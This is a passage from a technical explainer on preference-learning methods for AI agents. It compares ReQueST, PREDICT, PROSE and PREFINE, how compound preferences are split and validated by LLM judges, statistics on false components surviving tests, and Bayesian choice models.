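| True preferences | triangle, circle, pentagon | triangle, circle | 1 |
| "Likes green" replaces "likes circles" | triangle, circle, pentagon | triangle, pentagon | 0.6 |
| "Likes green" added to the true preferences | triangle, circle, pentagon | triangle, circle, pentagon | 0.8 |

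The user goes up for the circle and ignores the pentagon, which contradicts both wrong descriptions. With the 0.6 description, the agent goes down for the pentagon and scores 1 point, whereas the user scores 2. With the 0.8 description, the agent fetches both objects and also scores 2, because a neutral object doesn't reduce the score. It walks 12 steps instead of 8, but PICK UP doesn't count steps. An evaluation based only on points would miss this error, but a real user might notice the detour.

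An overlap of 0.6 is above PREDICT's average of 0.49. PREDICT collected 1.40 points per task, compared with 2.06 for an agent that knew the true preferences. Some of this shortfall probably comes from routes like the one in the first layout.

### Asking a person to judge simulated behaviour

An agent could find the second layout itself. It would simulate its behavior under each rival description on many random layouts, then pick a layout where the descriptions lead it to collect different objects. It can't simulate the user's answer, so it could wait until the user happens to face such a layout, or show the user the two routes and ask which one is better.

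*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method built around this kind of question. ReQueST predates preference descriptions written by language models. It trains a neural network, called a reward model, to predict how good or bad the user would find each action. Before the agent acts in the real environment, ReQueST generates examples of behaviour, asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and retrains the reward model on the answers. The user can stop once the reward model's predictions look right.

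ReQueST looks for four kinds of behaviour to ask about:

- behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree, since the answer will settle something
- behaviour that the reward model rates very highly, which exposes mistakes the agent would otherwise exploit
- behaviour that it rates very badly, which teaches it about dangers that rarely come up
- behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled before

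The second grid layout is an example of the first kind. The second kind may be more useful for an email assistant. The assistant would write an email that follows its description of the preference as fully as possible, then show it to the user. A condolence letter that opens with the weather and ends after four sentences would reveal both mistakes at once, including the one about the train, which the held-out emails might not reveal.

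The questions also have to make sense to the user. ReQueST chooses the behaviour τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the question is, p how likely the behaviour is to occur in the environment, and λ how much realism counts. In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues got the best results when they allowed only realistic behaviour. In a simple navigation task they had to allow unrealistic jumps, because the agent could otherwise never ask about a trap in the far corner of the map.

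That navigation task shows how the method catches an overfitted preference. In the first demonstrations, the agent moved up and to the right until it reached the goal. The reward model trained on them gave even higher rewards for moving further up and to the right. ReQueST then generated questions about points beyond the goal, and the answers showed that those points were neutral, which corrected the mistake before the agent acted on it. The final agent never entered the trap. Agents trained by methods limited to questions about places they had visited failed 75% of the time.

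Reddy and colleagues designed this test to be hard for the other methods by keeping the trap out of reach during training. When they tested the agents under the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes worse. The experiments also used simulated users that always gave the correct label.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the approach with people. An agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that a neural network could learn to simulate it. Judging clips of simulated behaviour took another 10 hours. The agent ate two of the three apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training with a standard trial-and-error method. Most of the remaining falls happened while the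 contractors were exploring.

Most of the human effort therefore went into building the simulator. An email assistant already has a simulator, because a language model can write a candidate email in seconds. But users won't spend 10 hours judging drafts to teach an assistant their style, so it would have to learn from a handful of questions.

*PRIMT* (2025) replaces the human judge with large pretrained models, which both generate the behaviour and judge it. It also makes copies of a behaviour that differ in only a few steps, so that a preference for one copy can be traced to those steps. A writing assistant could do the same with two emails that differ only in the remark about the weather. If a model judges them, though, the user has no chance to correct a mistake that the generator and the judge share. For example, both might well treat the remark as a friendly way to open an email.

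*Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026) has the user choose between two candidate responses. The system uses the choice to find the most suitable persona, a short description of how the agent should behave, in a fixed pool. It picks the second response partly for how much the user's choice would reduce its uncertainty. This happens while the person is using the agent, not before deployment. Choosing a response takes less effort than giving a correction, but the answer is less specific. Someone who prefers the shorter of two emails may like short emails, or may just dislike the joke in the longer one.

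## Splitting a compound preference into components

Refinement often leaves correct and incorrect preferences in the same description. For example, the final description for the podcast user correctly included archaic language but wrongly included an ending about harmony and enlightenment. If the agent tests the description as a whole, it gets only one result for both preferences, so PREDICT and PROSE split the description into components before testing it.

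### The splitting step

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues illustrate the step with the description "write a tweet with emojis and alliterations". The language model splits this into components, such as "use emojis" and "use alliterations". A complete list would also include "write a tweet", which their example leaves out.

The short prompt for this step contains the description and an instruction to list "a concise set of preferences", but it doesn't define a component or specify how small one should be. The resulting components are uneven. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues print one with a single requirement, "use ampersands for conjunctions", and another that still combines three, "include character interactions with informal dialogue and consistent rhyming couplets". The prompt for PICK UP is stricter. Each component must be exactly two words, "likes" or "dislikes" plus one colour or shape,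 so no compound can remain.

In PREDICT, the model splits the description after every revision, and the agent writes its next candidate output from the resulting list, so a bad split affects all later rounds. In PROSE, the agent keeps writing from the unsplit description, and the components matter only once testing begins.

### What separate tests save

Suppose the user loves emojis and avoids alliteration. An LLM judge reads the user's earlier texts and grades how well they support each preference, from -2 to +2. It gives "use emojis" +2 and "use alliterations" -2, so only the emoji preference is kept.

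The texts confirm the emoji half of the preference and contradict the alliteration half. A judge that grades the two together could reasonably answer "neutral" (0), but neither method keeps a preference that averages 0, so the agent drops the emojis along with the alliteration. If the judge gives the emojis more weight and answers "somewhat confirms" (+1), the agent keeps both. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, avoids this problem by requiring each criterion to test exactly one thing, so no answer can be both right and wrong under it. Single criteria are also easier to judge. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) point out in *Prosa* that an overall score requires a judge strong enough to combine many considerations into one number.

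The problem grows with the number of demands. Suppose a description makes four demands, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right. All four are right only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. A strict judge would therefore reject the description 59% of the time, even though an average of 3.2 of the four demands are right across all cases.

Splitting also makes a description easier to edit, because the user can delete "use alliterations" without touching the rest. It also lets the agent recombine what it has learned. Three components that can each be on or off give 2³ = 8 profiles (the PREDICT paper gives nine, probably by mistake). An agent that learned from tweets that the user likes emojis, and from emails that they like short sentences, could try both in a text message, although it would still have to check that both preferences apply there.

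*EXACT* (2026) avoids the need to split compound preferences by starting with a fixed list of separate attributes, such as conciseness, vividness and formality. It searches for the small subset that best explains which of two responses a user preferred. However, a fixed list can't represent a habit that its designers didn't think of, such as writing "&" for "and".

### Split and unsplit preferences compared

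Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran PREDICT on PLUME with and without the splitting step, using GPT-4o. The table gives the mean over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Measure | Task | Unsplit | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPCM | Summaries | 0.81 (0.13) | 0.78 (0.06) |
| PPCM | Emails | 1.09 (0.28) | 1.10 (0.10) |
| Similarity to true preferences | Summaries | 0.15 (0.02) | 0.27 (0.03) |
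| Similarity to true preferences | Emails | 0.13 (0.02) | 0.23 (0.02) |

Splitting brought the descriptions closer to the true preferences but did not clearly improve the output. Closeness was measured with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts. PLUME's true preferences are lists of short demands, so a split description may score higher partly because it has the same form. PREDICT scored almost as well (0.26 and 0.20) when it split preferences but skipped the testing, so removing wrong components explains little of the gain. The list form can't explain all of the gain, because another version that also split preferences, but never compared a candidate output with the user's text, scored only 0.17 and 0.16.

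The smaller variation between runs could matter more in practice, since a real user gets one run, not an average of five. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suggest that errors in a compound preference are hard to isolate, so the agent may keep the error or discard the whole preference. But five runs give only a rough estimate of variation. The variances differ by factors of about 4.7 and 7.8, both below the 9.6 needed for significance in a two-sided F-test at the 5% level.

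More recent work offers indirect evidence. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PARL, which turns a person's past writing into yes/no rules that each cover one demand. The paper compares PARL with an LLM judge that read the same writing and gave one overall score. The judge did reasonably well on Amazon reviews. On Reddit posts it rated generic text above what the users had written, and on news headlines its scores showed no clear pattern.

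PARL's training may explain part of the apparent advantage of separate rules, because it teaches the model that writes them to distinguish the user's texts from imitations. Qiu and colleagues measured how often a text passed all of a user's rules. With the untrained model, the pass rate for users' own reviews was only 0.1 percentage points higher than for the best imitations, and the rates for their posts and headlines were 0.7 and 1.2 points lower. After training, the pass rates for users' own reviews, posts and headlines were 2.6, 7.8 and 1.8 points higher than for the best imitations. So splitting alone did not produce rules that captured what was distinctive about a person.

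### What splitting can damage

Components can each pass their tests and still leave out part of the original preference. Suppose the agent replaces "write a tweet" with "use hashtags", "use emojis" and "use attention-grabbing phrasing". All three may pass, but an agent that follows them could still write four long paragraphs, because none of them limits length.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that PREDICT often split formats up in this way, and they suspect that this is why it did worse than copying on summaries. Every user in the summary task wants a particular format. An agent that copied the style of earlier texts, with no description, had a PPCM of 1.07 on that task, against 0.78 for PREDICT. On emails, where the preferences are mostly about tone and wording, the two scored about the same (1.11 and 1.10).

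Splitting is probably not the only reason a format goes missing. In the PROSE log for the tweet user, none of the five unsplit descriptions mentions a tweet, so the format was missing before the split. Splitting can also preserve a format, as in the printed component "employ a simplified screenplay format focusing on dialogue and voiceover".

It would therefore help to ask the model about format separately. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) describes a style profile with labelled entries, including ones for layout and sentence length. In one example, the profile correctly predicted that an author's next abstract would be a single unbroken paragraph. For a Reddit user, the profile called for a numbered list of suggestions, but the user wrote them in running text, so a format component still needs testing like any other.

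A wrong qualifier can also make the test reject a correct preference. One PLUME user wanted rhetorical questions, and PROSE inferred "use rhetorical questions sparingly". The test removed this component because the user asked such questions more often than "sparingly" implies. If the model had put the preference for rhetorical questions and their frequency in separate components, the preference would probably have passed.

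The order of the components also matters. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues at first sorted them by length before merging them into a description, which lowered performance by 11% on average compared with keeping the model's own order. If that figure is on the percentile scale, as their other percentages are, it is almost as large as the combined 12-point gain from refinement and verification. They don't report the experiment in detail, but they point to other evidence that language models are sensitive to the order of a list. Sorting may hurt performance because it puts "use emojis" ahead of "write in the style of a tweet", which separates details from the format they belong to. The safest choice is to keep the original order, even when deleting components.

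### Writing a conditional component

Some components make sense only together with another. For example, "ask only one" means nothing unless the text contains rhetorical questions, so the agent should write "if the text contains rhetorical questions, ask only one".

Other components hold only in certain situations. Someone may use emojis in every tweet but never in a work email. If the agent splits "write tweets with emojis" into "write tweets" and "use emojis", the work emails will count as evidence against "use emojis".

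Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, introduce a memory format that can prevent this. Each record holds one belief about the user in four fields: the claim, the evidence for it, its scope (where it applies) and its status (whether the user has since changed or withdrawn it). In one of their examples, an oat-milk order has the scope "this delivery only", so the agent remembers the exact order without adding oat milk to every later one. The emoji preference would look like this:

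*Use emojis | evidence: tweets of 3, 9 and 14 May | scope: tweets | status: active*

The agent would test this component on other tweets. It should leave work emails out of the average, because counting them as neutral would pull the score towards 0 and could remove a correct component. It should still check the work emails separately, because if they also contain emojis, the condition is unnecessary. The condition must be something the agent can recognise before it acts, such as the type of text or the recipient.

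Conditions make overfitting easier. "When writing to the landlord after a storm, open with the weather" fits the landlord email, but no other email in the mailbox meets the condition, so none can test it. A conditional component should count as untested until the agent has seen it hold in another example that meets the condition.

Lu and colleagues also trained a version that wrote plain bullet points without the evidence, scope and status fields. Including the fields raised two agents' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about what would suit a user by 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points. In tool use, average scores were slightly higher with the fields, but both agents completed fewer tasks in all four attempts than with plain bullets (13.1% against 17.3% for one agent, and 12.8% against 13.6% for the other). The fields may therefore not make an agent's actions more reliable, although a plain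 bullet can also state a condition.

### When to stop splitting

The agent can ask two questions about each proposed component:

- Could it be true of this user while the other components are false?
- Does it change the output by itself?

"Use emojis" and "use alliterations" are valid components because they are different demands and each changes the output on its own. "Use emojis" and "add small pictures to the text" are the same demand, so the agent should merge them. The agent should not split "use alliterations" into "choose words with the same first letter" and "put those words next to each other", since neither part produces alliteration alone. "Write clearly" is not a useful component either, because a language model does this anyway.

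The agent can answer the second question by simulation. It writes several drafts with the component and several without, and an LLM judge checks whether the two sets differ consistently. Several drafts of each kind are needed because drafts vary even when the instructions don't change.

The wording of a component can also suggest whether it needs further splitting. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading criteria, describes the smallest kind of criterion as one where the judge answers "whether" rather than "how much". "Be playful" is a matter of degree and may combine several demands, whereas "use at least one emoji" has a yes or no answer. Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a method described by Malaquias Jr. et al., splits broad criteria and then removes any that overlap or conflict. It is designed for grading answers in general, but an agent could clean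 up a list of user preferences in the same way.

An agent that asks both questions can still split a preference too far. If it splits a preference for low cost into separate rules about restaurants, cars and attractions, each rule passes both questions, but none covers flights. The agent should keep the general preference if it correctly predicts choices that the parts don't cover. The same applies to "write a tweet", which also limits the length.

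### Keeping one hypothesis with several constraints

PREFINE, the tool-calling method, doesn't split compound preferences. It stores one short hypothesis about the user, which can contain several constraints. One example from Yoon and colleagues covers both low cost and a favourite celebrity. The text PREFINE adds to the agent's prompt averages 26 tokens, compared with 97 to 1,083 for the other memory systems in the paper's tests.

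PREFINE accepts or rejects the whole hypothesis, so it could reject a correct preference for emojis along with an incorrect one for alliteration. But a rejection comes with written feedback, which the model uses to revise the hypothesis. If the feedback says that only the alliteration is wrong, the agent can keep the emojis. This depends on the model identifying which half is wrong, whereas separate tests check each half every time.

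PREFINE outperformed the other memory systems, but Yoon and colleagues don't compare it with a version that splits its hypotheses, so their results don't isolate the effect of keeping each hypothesis whole. Their evaluation could also miss a hypothesis that is half wrong. In MPT, 164 of the 459 histories support two to four preferences, and when they checked the final hypotheses by hand, they counted a hypothesis as correct if it captured at least one of those preferences. Each request also depends on a single preference, and they did not evaluate how well an agent chooses between several constraints in one hypothesis.

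A single hypothesis is probably enough when the preferences are few and general, like the five in MPT. Writing style involves many specific habits, so the agent has more to gain from testing each one separately.

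## Testing each component on other examples

After the agent splits its description into separate claims about the user, some of those claims may rest on a single email. PREDICT and PROSE compare each claim with the user's other examples and delete any that those examples don't support.

### The scoring rule

An LLM judge reads one component and one user example, then picks one of five verdicts: strongly confirms (+2), somewhat confirms (+1), neutral (0), somewhat contradicts (-1) or strongly contradicts (-2). The agent repeats this for each of the n examples it has retrieved and takes the mean:

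v = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

If v is below a threshold, the agent drops the component. The scale resembles PPCM's, but PPCM measures how well the agent's text matches a true preference. This score measures how well the user's text matches an inferred preference, so an agent working for a real person can compute it.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues set the threshold at 0.25 for PREDICT. For PROSE, they tried five values between 0 and 1 on each language model and chose 0.25 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.5 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and 0.75 for Qwen2.5 72B. The best threshold doesn't simply rise with the model's ability, so a developer who switches models would have to tune it again.

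Here is what the rule does with three sets of scores:

| Scores on three examples | Mean | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | keep | drop | drop |
| +2, 0, 0 | 0.67 | keep | keep | drop |
| +2, +2, -2 | 0.67 | keep | keep | drop |

The last two rows have the same mean but need different fixes. The weather rule could score +2, 0, 0, with strong support from the landlord email and none from the other two examples, so it needs more examples or should be deleted. A preference for emojis could score +2, +2, -2 if the user fills two tweets with them and then writes a formal email to a bank. That preference probably needs a condition, such as "in tweets". An agent that stores only the mean can't tell which fix to make, so it should keep the individual scores and recheck any example that scored -2.

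With three examples, the three thresholds require a total of 1, 2 or 3 points out of a possible 6. With only one example, the thresholds are equivalent, because a single "somewhat confirms" passes all three.

The score also depends on how the judge treats absence. The prompt only asks whether the writing confirms or contradicts the preference, so the judge could rate an email with no remark about the weather as either neutral or contradicting "open with a remark about the weather". If the judge answers "neutral", the weather rule scores 0.67. If it answers "somewhat contradicts", the rule scores (2 - 1 - 1) / 3 = 0, and the agent drops it at every threshold given above. It would be better to ask the judge whether the example gave the user an opportunity to show the preference. Any email can open with the weather, so leaving it out should count against the rule. But an email with no list in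 it isn't evidence of whether the user likes numbered lists, so the agent should leave that email out of the mean.

Another problem with the PICK UP prompt is that it offers the judge all five verdicts but specifies an answer format with only three: confirms, contradicts or neutral. A judge that follows the format can't indicate whether its verdict is +1 or +2.

### The minimum number of tests

PREDICT tests a component on at least two user examples before dropping it, or at least three in PICK UP, where the text leaves out the user's path. This stops one bad verdict from removing a correct component. The published description of PROSE includes no minimum.

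Early on, though, every component stays in the description untested. Each simulated user has five examples. If only earlier examples count as tests, as PREDICT's pseudocode suggests, the agent can't drop anything until it has learned from the third piece of writing, or from the fourth layout in PICK UP. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues score four attempts per user, leaving out the first because no agent has learned anything by then. The filter would therefore affect at most two of the four scored attempts in writing and one of the four in PICK UP.

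An agent that acts for someone should label such components "untested", because a lack of contradicting examples is a weaker reason to book a hotel than three supporting examples.

### A possible error in the pseudocode

The pseudocode in both papers doesn't match the papers' description of the rule. It creates the list of scores once, before the loop over components, and never empties it, so each component after the first gets the mean of its own scores and those of every earlier component.

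Suppose the agent tests three components on three examples, in this order:

| Component | Scores | Own mean | Mean as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use emojis | +2, +2, +2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Open with the weather | 0, 0, -1 | -0.33 | 0.83 |
| Use short sentences | +1, 0, +1 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The weather rule passes only because the agent tests the emojis first. If the agent tests the same components in reverse order, the weather rule scores 0.17 and fails. A correct component could likewise fail because it came after several bad ones.

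This is probably a slip in the write-up. Both papers describe a separate mean for each component, and the PROSE paper also gives it as a formula. The printed examples fit that description. In one, PROSE removed "include personal details about characters" from the middle of a list whose other components were mostly correct, and a running mean would rarely remove a single item like that. Apple's *PROSE* repository contains the paper's code and a command that displays a full sequence of prompts. Anyone who reuses the code should check that it starts a new list of scores for each component. They should also check what the judge receives, because the PROSE pseudocode passes it the whole description while the printed prompt contains a single component. If the code pools the scores, the published experiments tested a worse filter than the one the paper describes.

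### What validation gained

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran PREDICT with and without validation to measure its effect. The gains are in points on the percentile scale, and the last column gives the standard deviation over five runs, first without validation and then with it.

| Task | Without | With | Gain | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICK UP (points per task) | 1.25 | 1.40 | 7.0 | 0.17 and 0.15 |
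| Emails (PPCM) | 0.95 | 1.10 | 5.2 | 0.15 and 0.10 |
| Summaries (PPCM) | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.6 | 0.18 and 0.06 |

The paper's text swaps the last two gains, giving 5.2 for summaries and 1.6 for emails, but the figures above follow from the scores in its results table.

None of these gains is clearly larger than chance could produce. If the runs are independent, the t statistics are about 1.5, 1.9 and 0.6, and with five runs per version the threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 2.3. All three gains are in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect. The PICK UP result is suspiciously large. If the filter could act on only one scored attempt in four, it would have to add 28 points on that attempt to raise the average by 7. The preferences barely improved, with overlap rising from 0.48 to 0.49.

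For PROSE, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report a gain of 1.7 points in PPCM and 1.5 points in the similarity between the inferred and true preferences. PPCM rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. The change in the length of the descriptions is easier to see:

| Model | Threshold | Characters without validation | Characters with validation | Gain in PPCM |
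|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.25 | 749 | 652 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 | 749 | 638 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.75 | 971 | 755 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 502 | 490 | 0.07 |

These are averages over the two writing tasks. Descriptions became about 15% shorter overall, and the model with the strictest threshold cut the most. GPT-4o's email descriptions grew a little, perhaps because an agent that inherits fewer components adds more new ones during refinement. Even after validation, the average description was about five times as long as the true preferences.

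Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues conclude from the learning logs that removing components did little for the score because the removed components were mostly harmless. Some, such as "be concise and direct", required what the model does anyway. Others, such as "include personal details about characters", came from one article and made no difference when the next article had no characters. PPCM rarely penalises extra demands, so removing them hardly affects the score.

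This explanation is plausible. The benefit could be larger for an agent that books hotels, where extra demands do more harm, but neither paper tests such a task.

### PREFINE's loop

The benefit from checking was much larger for PREFINE, the tool-calling method, which updates its single hypothesis about the user after every session in three steps:

1. A generator proposes a new hypothesis from the old one, the latest session and the tool calls in that session.
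2. A verifier compares the proposal with the user's whole history so far. It checks whether the evidence supports the hypothesis, whether it is general enough, whether an agent could act on it, and whether it holds over time.
3. If the verifier accepts the proposal, it replaces the old hypothesis. If not, the verifier writes feedback, a refiner revises the proposal, and the verifier checks it again, for up to five revisions.

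Yoon and colleagues trace these steps for the thrifty user who has never booked a flight. After the user rents a compact car, the generator proposes "prefers compact cars". The verifier rejects this because it rests on one session and only restates what the user picked. The refiner changes it to "prefers budget-friendly options", which fits the calls from all seven sessions so far, and the verifier accepts it.

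Yoon and colleagues removed some of the steps to see which ones matter. The scores below are F1 scores for the tool call's arguments, averaged over three language models. A request without session context consists only of a message like "Book a flight for my trip". A request with context also includes earlier turns that supply details such as the destination.

| How the agent learns about the user | Without session context | With session context |
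|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt, no hypothesis | 29.7 | 52.0 |
| Generator alone | 21.5 | 51.2 |
| Generator and five unverified refinements | 13.4 | 50.4 |
| Generator, verifier and one refinement | 55.7 | 63.8 |
| Generator, verifier and up to five refinements | 57.9 | 66.5 |

Refining without a verifier made results worse. A single verified refinement gave most of the benefit, and allowing ten brought no further gain.

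Verification added 36 points here and only 1.7 in PROSE, partly because the scores measure different things. A wrong argument in a tool call lowers the score, while a superfluous instruction in PLUME usually doesn't. The methods also use their checks differently. PROSE compares each draft with the user's own text during refinement, so the description has already been partly checked against the evidence when validation begins, and validation can only delete from it. PREFINE's unverified version rewrites its hypothesis five times without new evidence or feedback. It also keeps only one hypothesis, so a bad update can erase everything the agent had learned.

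Another possible explanation is that the verifier gives the generator more evidence. The verifier is the only part of PREFINE that receives the whole history, while the generator receives just the old hypothesis and the latest session. For example, feedback that a proposal ignores the cheap restaurant in session 3 gives the generator information it didn't have. Some of the 36 points may therefore have appeared even if the verifier had not accepted or rejected any proposals.

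Access to the entire history probably isn't the full explanation, since the model in the first row of the table read all of it and scored only 29.7. But that model had to infer the preference and fill in the argument in one step, without writing a hypothesis first. A fair comparison would let the generator read the whole history with no verifier, or restrict the verifier to the latest session. Yoon and colleagues report neither, so their results show that the verifier helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from testing.

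Part of the benefit may also come from better wording. Two of the four criteria, generality and usefulness to an agent, have little to do with whether the hypothesis is true. In a sample of 575 rejections, 64.4% were for insufficient evidence or for being too specific. For example, "Prefers compact cars" may well be true of a user, but it doesn't help an agent choose a flight.

Yoon and colleagues compared the final hypothesis for each of the 459 histories with the user's known preferences. The verifier had accepted 79 hypotheses (17.2%) that contradicted those preferences. On requests without context, agents with a contradictory hypothesis still scored 52.1, compared with 62.9 for the rest. A decent task score is therefore weak evidence that the agent's hypothesis is correct.

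### How many false components survive by chance

A false component can pass a test by luck. If a user's emails cover many topics, some will mention a pet or end with a question, and any of these can seem to confirm a guess. The more components the agent tests, the more false ones it will keep. This is a particular concern for PROSE, which collects components from every version of the description.

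Suppose the agent has 20 false components and each has a 30% chance of being confirmed by any one example. If it keeps only components that pass every test, the expected number of survivors is:

- after one test, 20 × 0.3 = 6
- after two tests, 20 × 0.3² = 1.8
- after three tests, 20 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.5

Requiring each component to pass all three tests would remove nearly all of the false ones. But true components also fail sometimes, because the user didn't show the preference in that email or the judge missed it. If a true component passes each test 80% of the time, it passes all three only 51% of the time (0.8³), so the agent would discard about half of the true components.

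It can do better by using more examples and tolerating a failure:

| Rule for keeping a component | False components kept, out of 20 | True components kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.5 | 51% |
| 2 of 3 | 4.3 | 90% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.6 | 74% |

Requiring four confirmations out of five lets through about as many false components as requiring three out of three, but keeps far more true ones. If the list also contained five true components, about 36% of the components that passed would be false under the "2 of 2" rule, and about 14% under "4 of 5". The 30% and 80% are assumptions, and an agent's developers would have to estimate both for their own judge and users.

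Passing every test also says less than it seems to. Suppose a component passes five tests out of five. How often does the preference really show up in this user's emails? If the true rate is p, the chance of five confirmations in a row is p⁵. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

so the 95% lower bound is 55%. In other words, a habit that appears in only 55% of the user's emails would still produce a perfect record one time in twenty. With three out of three, the bound is 37%. The agent would need 29 confirmations in a row to push it above 90%, and very few users will supply 29 comparable examples for each component.

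All of these figures assume that the tests of a component are independent, so a lucky confirmation from one example doesn't make another more likely. The components don't have to be independent of each other for the expected numbers to hold. Real examples are often not independent. Emails from the same train journey, for instance, are all short for the same reason. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues label the component "highlight internal conflict" as incorrect but related to the content of many chat forum posts, and every further post about someone's inner turmoil would confirm it again. The judge can also make the same mistake each time. In the worst case, when one confirmation guarantees the rest, three tests filter out no more false components than one, and the expected number that survive is six instead of 0.5.

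The effect is similar when a component is tested on the example that suggested it. That example will almost always confirm the component, so three tests are effectively two, and the expected number of false survivors rises from 0.5 to 1.8.

Test examples are most useful when they differ from each other. An agent will usually learn more from three emails sent to different people, on different days and from different devices, than from five replies in one thread.

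### Predicting the user's next choice

Under the scoring rule, a judge decides whether an example fits a preference. A judge who already knows what the user chose can find a way to fit almost any choice to the preference, so prediction is a harder test. Before the agent sees which flight the user picks, it writes down how likely each option is under the preference, then compares these probabilities with the user's choice.

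Log-loss is a natural way to score this. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the option the user chose. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes score much worse than hesitant ones. With two options, a guess of 50% scores 0.69. An agent that gave the chosen option 80% scores 0.22, and one that gave it 20% scores 1.61.

Tests of a model's predictions should count its confidence as well as its accuracy. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) asked a language model to predict people's choices between a petrol car and an electric one. The model was right 49.4% of the time, about the same as a method that began with no information about preferences (48.5%). But its log-loss was higher (1.16 against 0.70) because it was often confident and wrong. Such a model would badly mislead an agent that acts only on confident predictions.

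To test a single component, the agent can predict the user's choice twice, with the component and without it. For a choice that most people make anyway, such as an economy flight, the comparison will show that the component added almost nothing. The test also penalises false components that change the prediction.

The method works best when the options are few and explicit, as with flights or hotels. It works less well for emails, because there is no short list of emails the user might have written. Two different preferences can also predict the same choice, as the PICK UP example with the green pentagon showed, so a correct prediction is evidence only against explanations that predicted a different choice.

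### Updating a probability

With a threshold, the agent must either keep a component or drop it. It can instead assign each preference a probability and use Bayes' rule to update it after each choice the user makes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a traveller is thrifty, and that thrifty travellers book a one-star hotel 40% of the time, compared with 10% for everyone else. One such booking multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability to 80%. A second raises it to 94%. If the traveller then books a four-star hotel, which thrifty travellers do 10% of the time and everyone else does 40% of the time, the probability falls back to 80%.

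This has the same weakness as the mean score. Two cheap bookings and one expensive one leave the agent at 80%, and so does one cheap booking on its own. The agent can separate the two cases only if it also considers a third possibility, for example that the traveller is thrifty on personal trips but not on work trips. Say each of the three possibilities starts at one third, and someone who is thrifty only on personal trips books like a thrifty traveller on those and like everyone else on work trips. If the cheap hotels were for personal trips and the expensive one was for work, the conditional preference ends up at 76%. After a single cheap personal booking it would be at 44%, level with plain thrift. (The agent should think of the condition before it sees the bookings, or it can invent one to fit any record.)

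Arcanjo and colleagues use a more general version of this idea. Each user has a list of weights β, one for each attribute of an option, such as price or travel time. If option j has attributes xⱼ, the probability that the user chooses it is

P(j) = exp(xⱼ · β) / Σₗ exp(xₗ · β)

where the sum runs over all the options. The agent starts with a rough guess at β and updates it after every choice. The starting guess comes from a language model, which answers questions in familiar units, such as how many Swiss francs this traveller would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30 francs, then one extra minute of travel counts as much as half a franc on the fare.

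Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven sets of choices, mostly from surveys, with 100 people held out from each. For each person, they set three choices aside, revealed the others one at a time, and measured how well the method predicted the three. Before it had seen any choices, the method was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than one that started with no information. Having a language model predict directly from the same past choices was never significantly better than updating the weights, and was up to 18 points less accurate. On three of the seven sets, the language model's starting guess no longer improved accuracy after a single observed choice, which is a good reason to let the user's behaviour quickly outweigh the model's assumptions.

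Arcanjo and colleagues also found that when the model stated a plausible range for each of its answers, the ranges were far too narrow. On the one dataset where they examined this, they had to widen the ranges about 16 times before the method learned from new choices as fast as it did with a fixed, broad range. This matters for any agent that asks a language model how sure it is.

The approach also assumes that each choice is independent of the others once the weights are known, and that the weights stay the same. A user who books the same hotel out of habit violates the first assumption, and one who has just had a pay rise violates the second. The options also need measurable attributes, so the approach suits an agent that books travel much better than one that writes emails.

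### Checking that a claim has evidence and an effect

A language model may cite a receipt as evidence for a preference that it would have inferred from the user's age anyway, or list a preference and then ignore it when choosing a product. *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROVE-REC, a recommendation system with a test for each problem.

PROVE-REC works in two passes. In the first, a language model reads the user's past purchases and reviews and writes a few claims, each with a reference to the reviews that support it. In the second, the model recommends a product with access only to the claims and the cited reviews.

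In the paper's main example, a user praised a pair of headphones as comfortable, complained about the battery in some earbuds and liked the microphone on a headset. The model claims that the user values comfort and cites the headphone review. To test whether the claim depends on that review, PROVE-REC hides the review and measures how likely the model is to make the claim. Then it hides a comparable review that the model didn't cite, such as the one about the microphone, and measures again:

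grounding = log-score of the claim with the other review hidden - log-score with the cited review hidden

A positive result means the claim depends more on the cited review than on the other one. The comparison is necessary because hiding any text can change the output slightly.

To test whether the claim affects the recommendation, PROVE-REC deletes the claim but leaves the cited reviews in place. It then measures how far the product that the user really bought next is ahead of its closest competitor:

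influence = lead with the claim - lead without it

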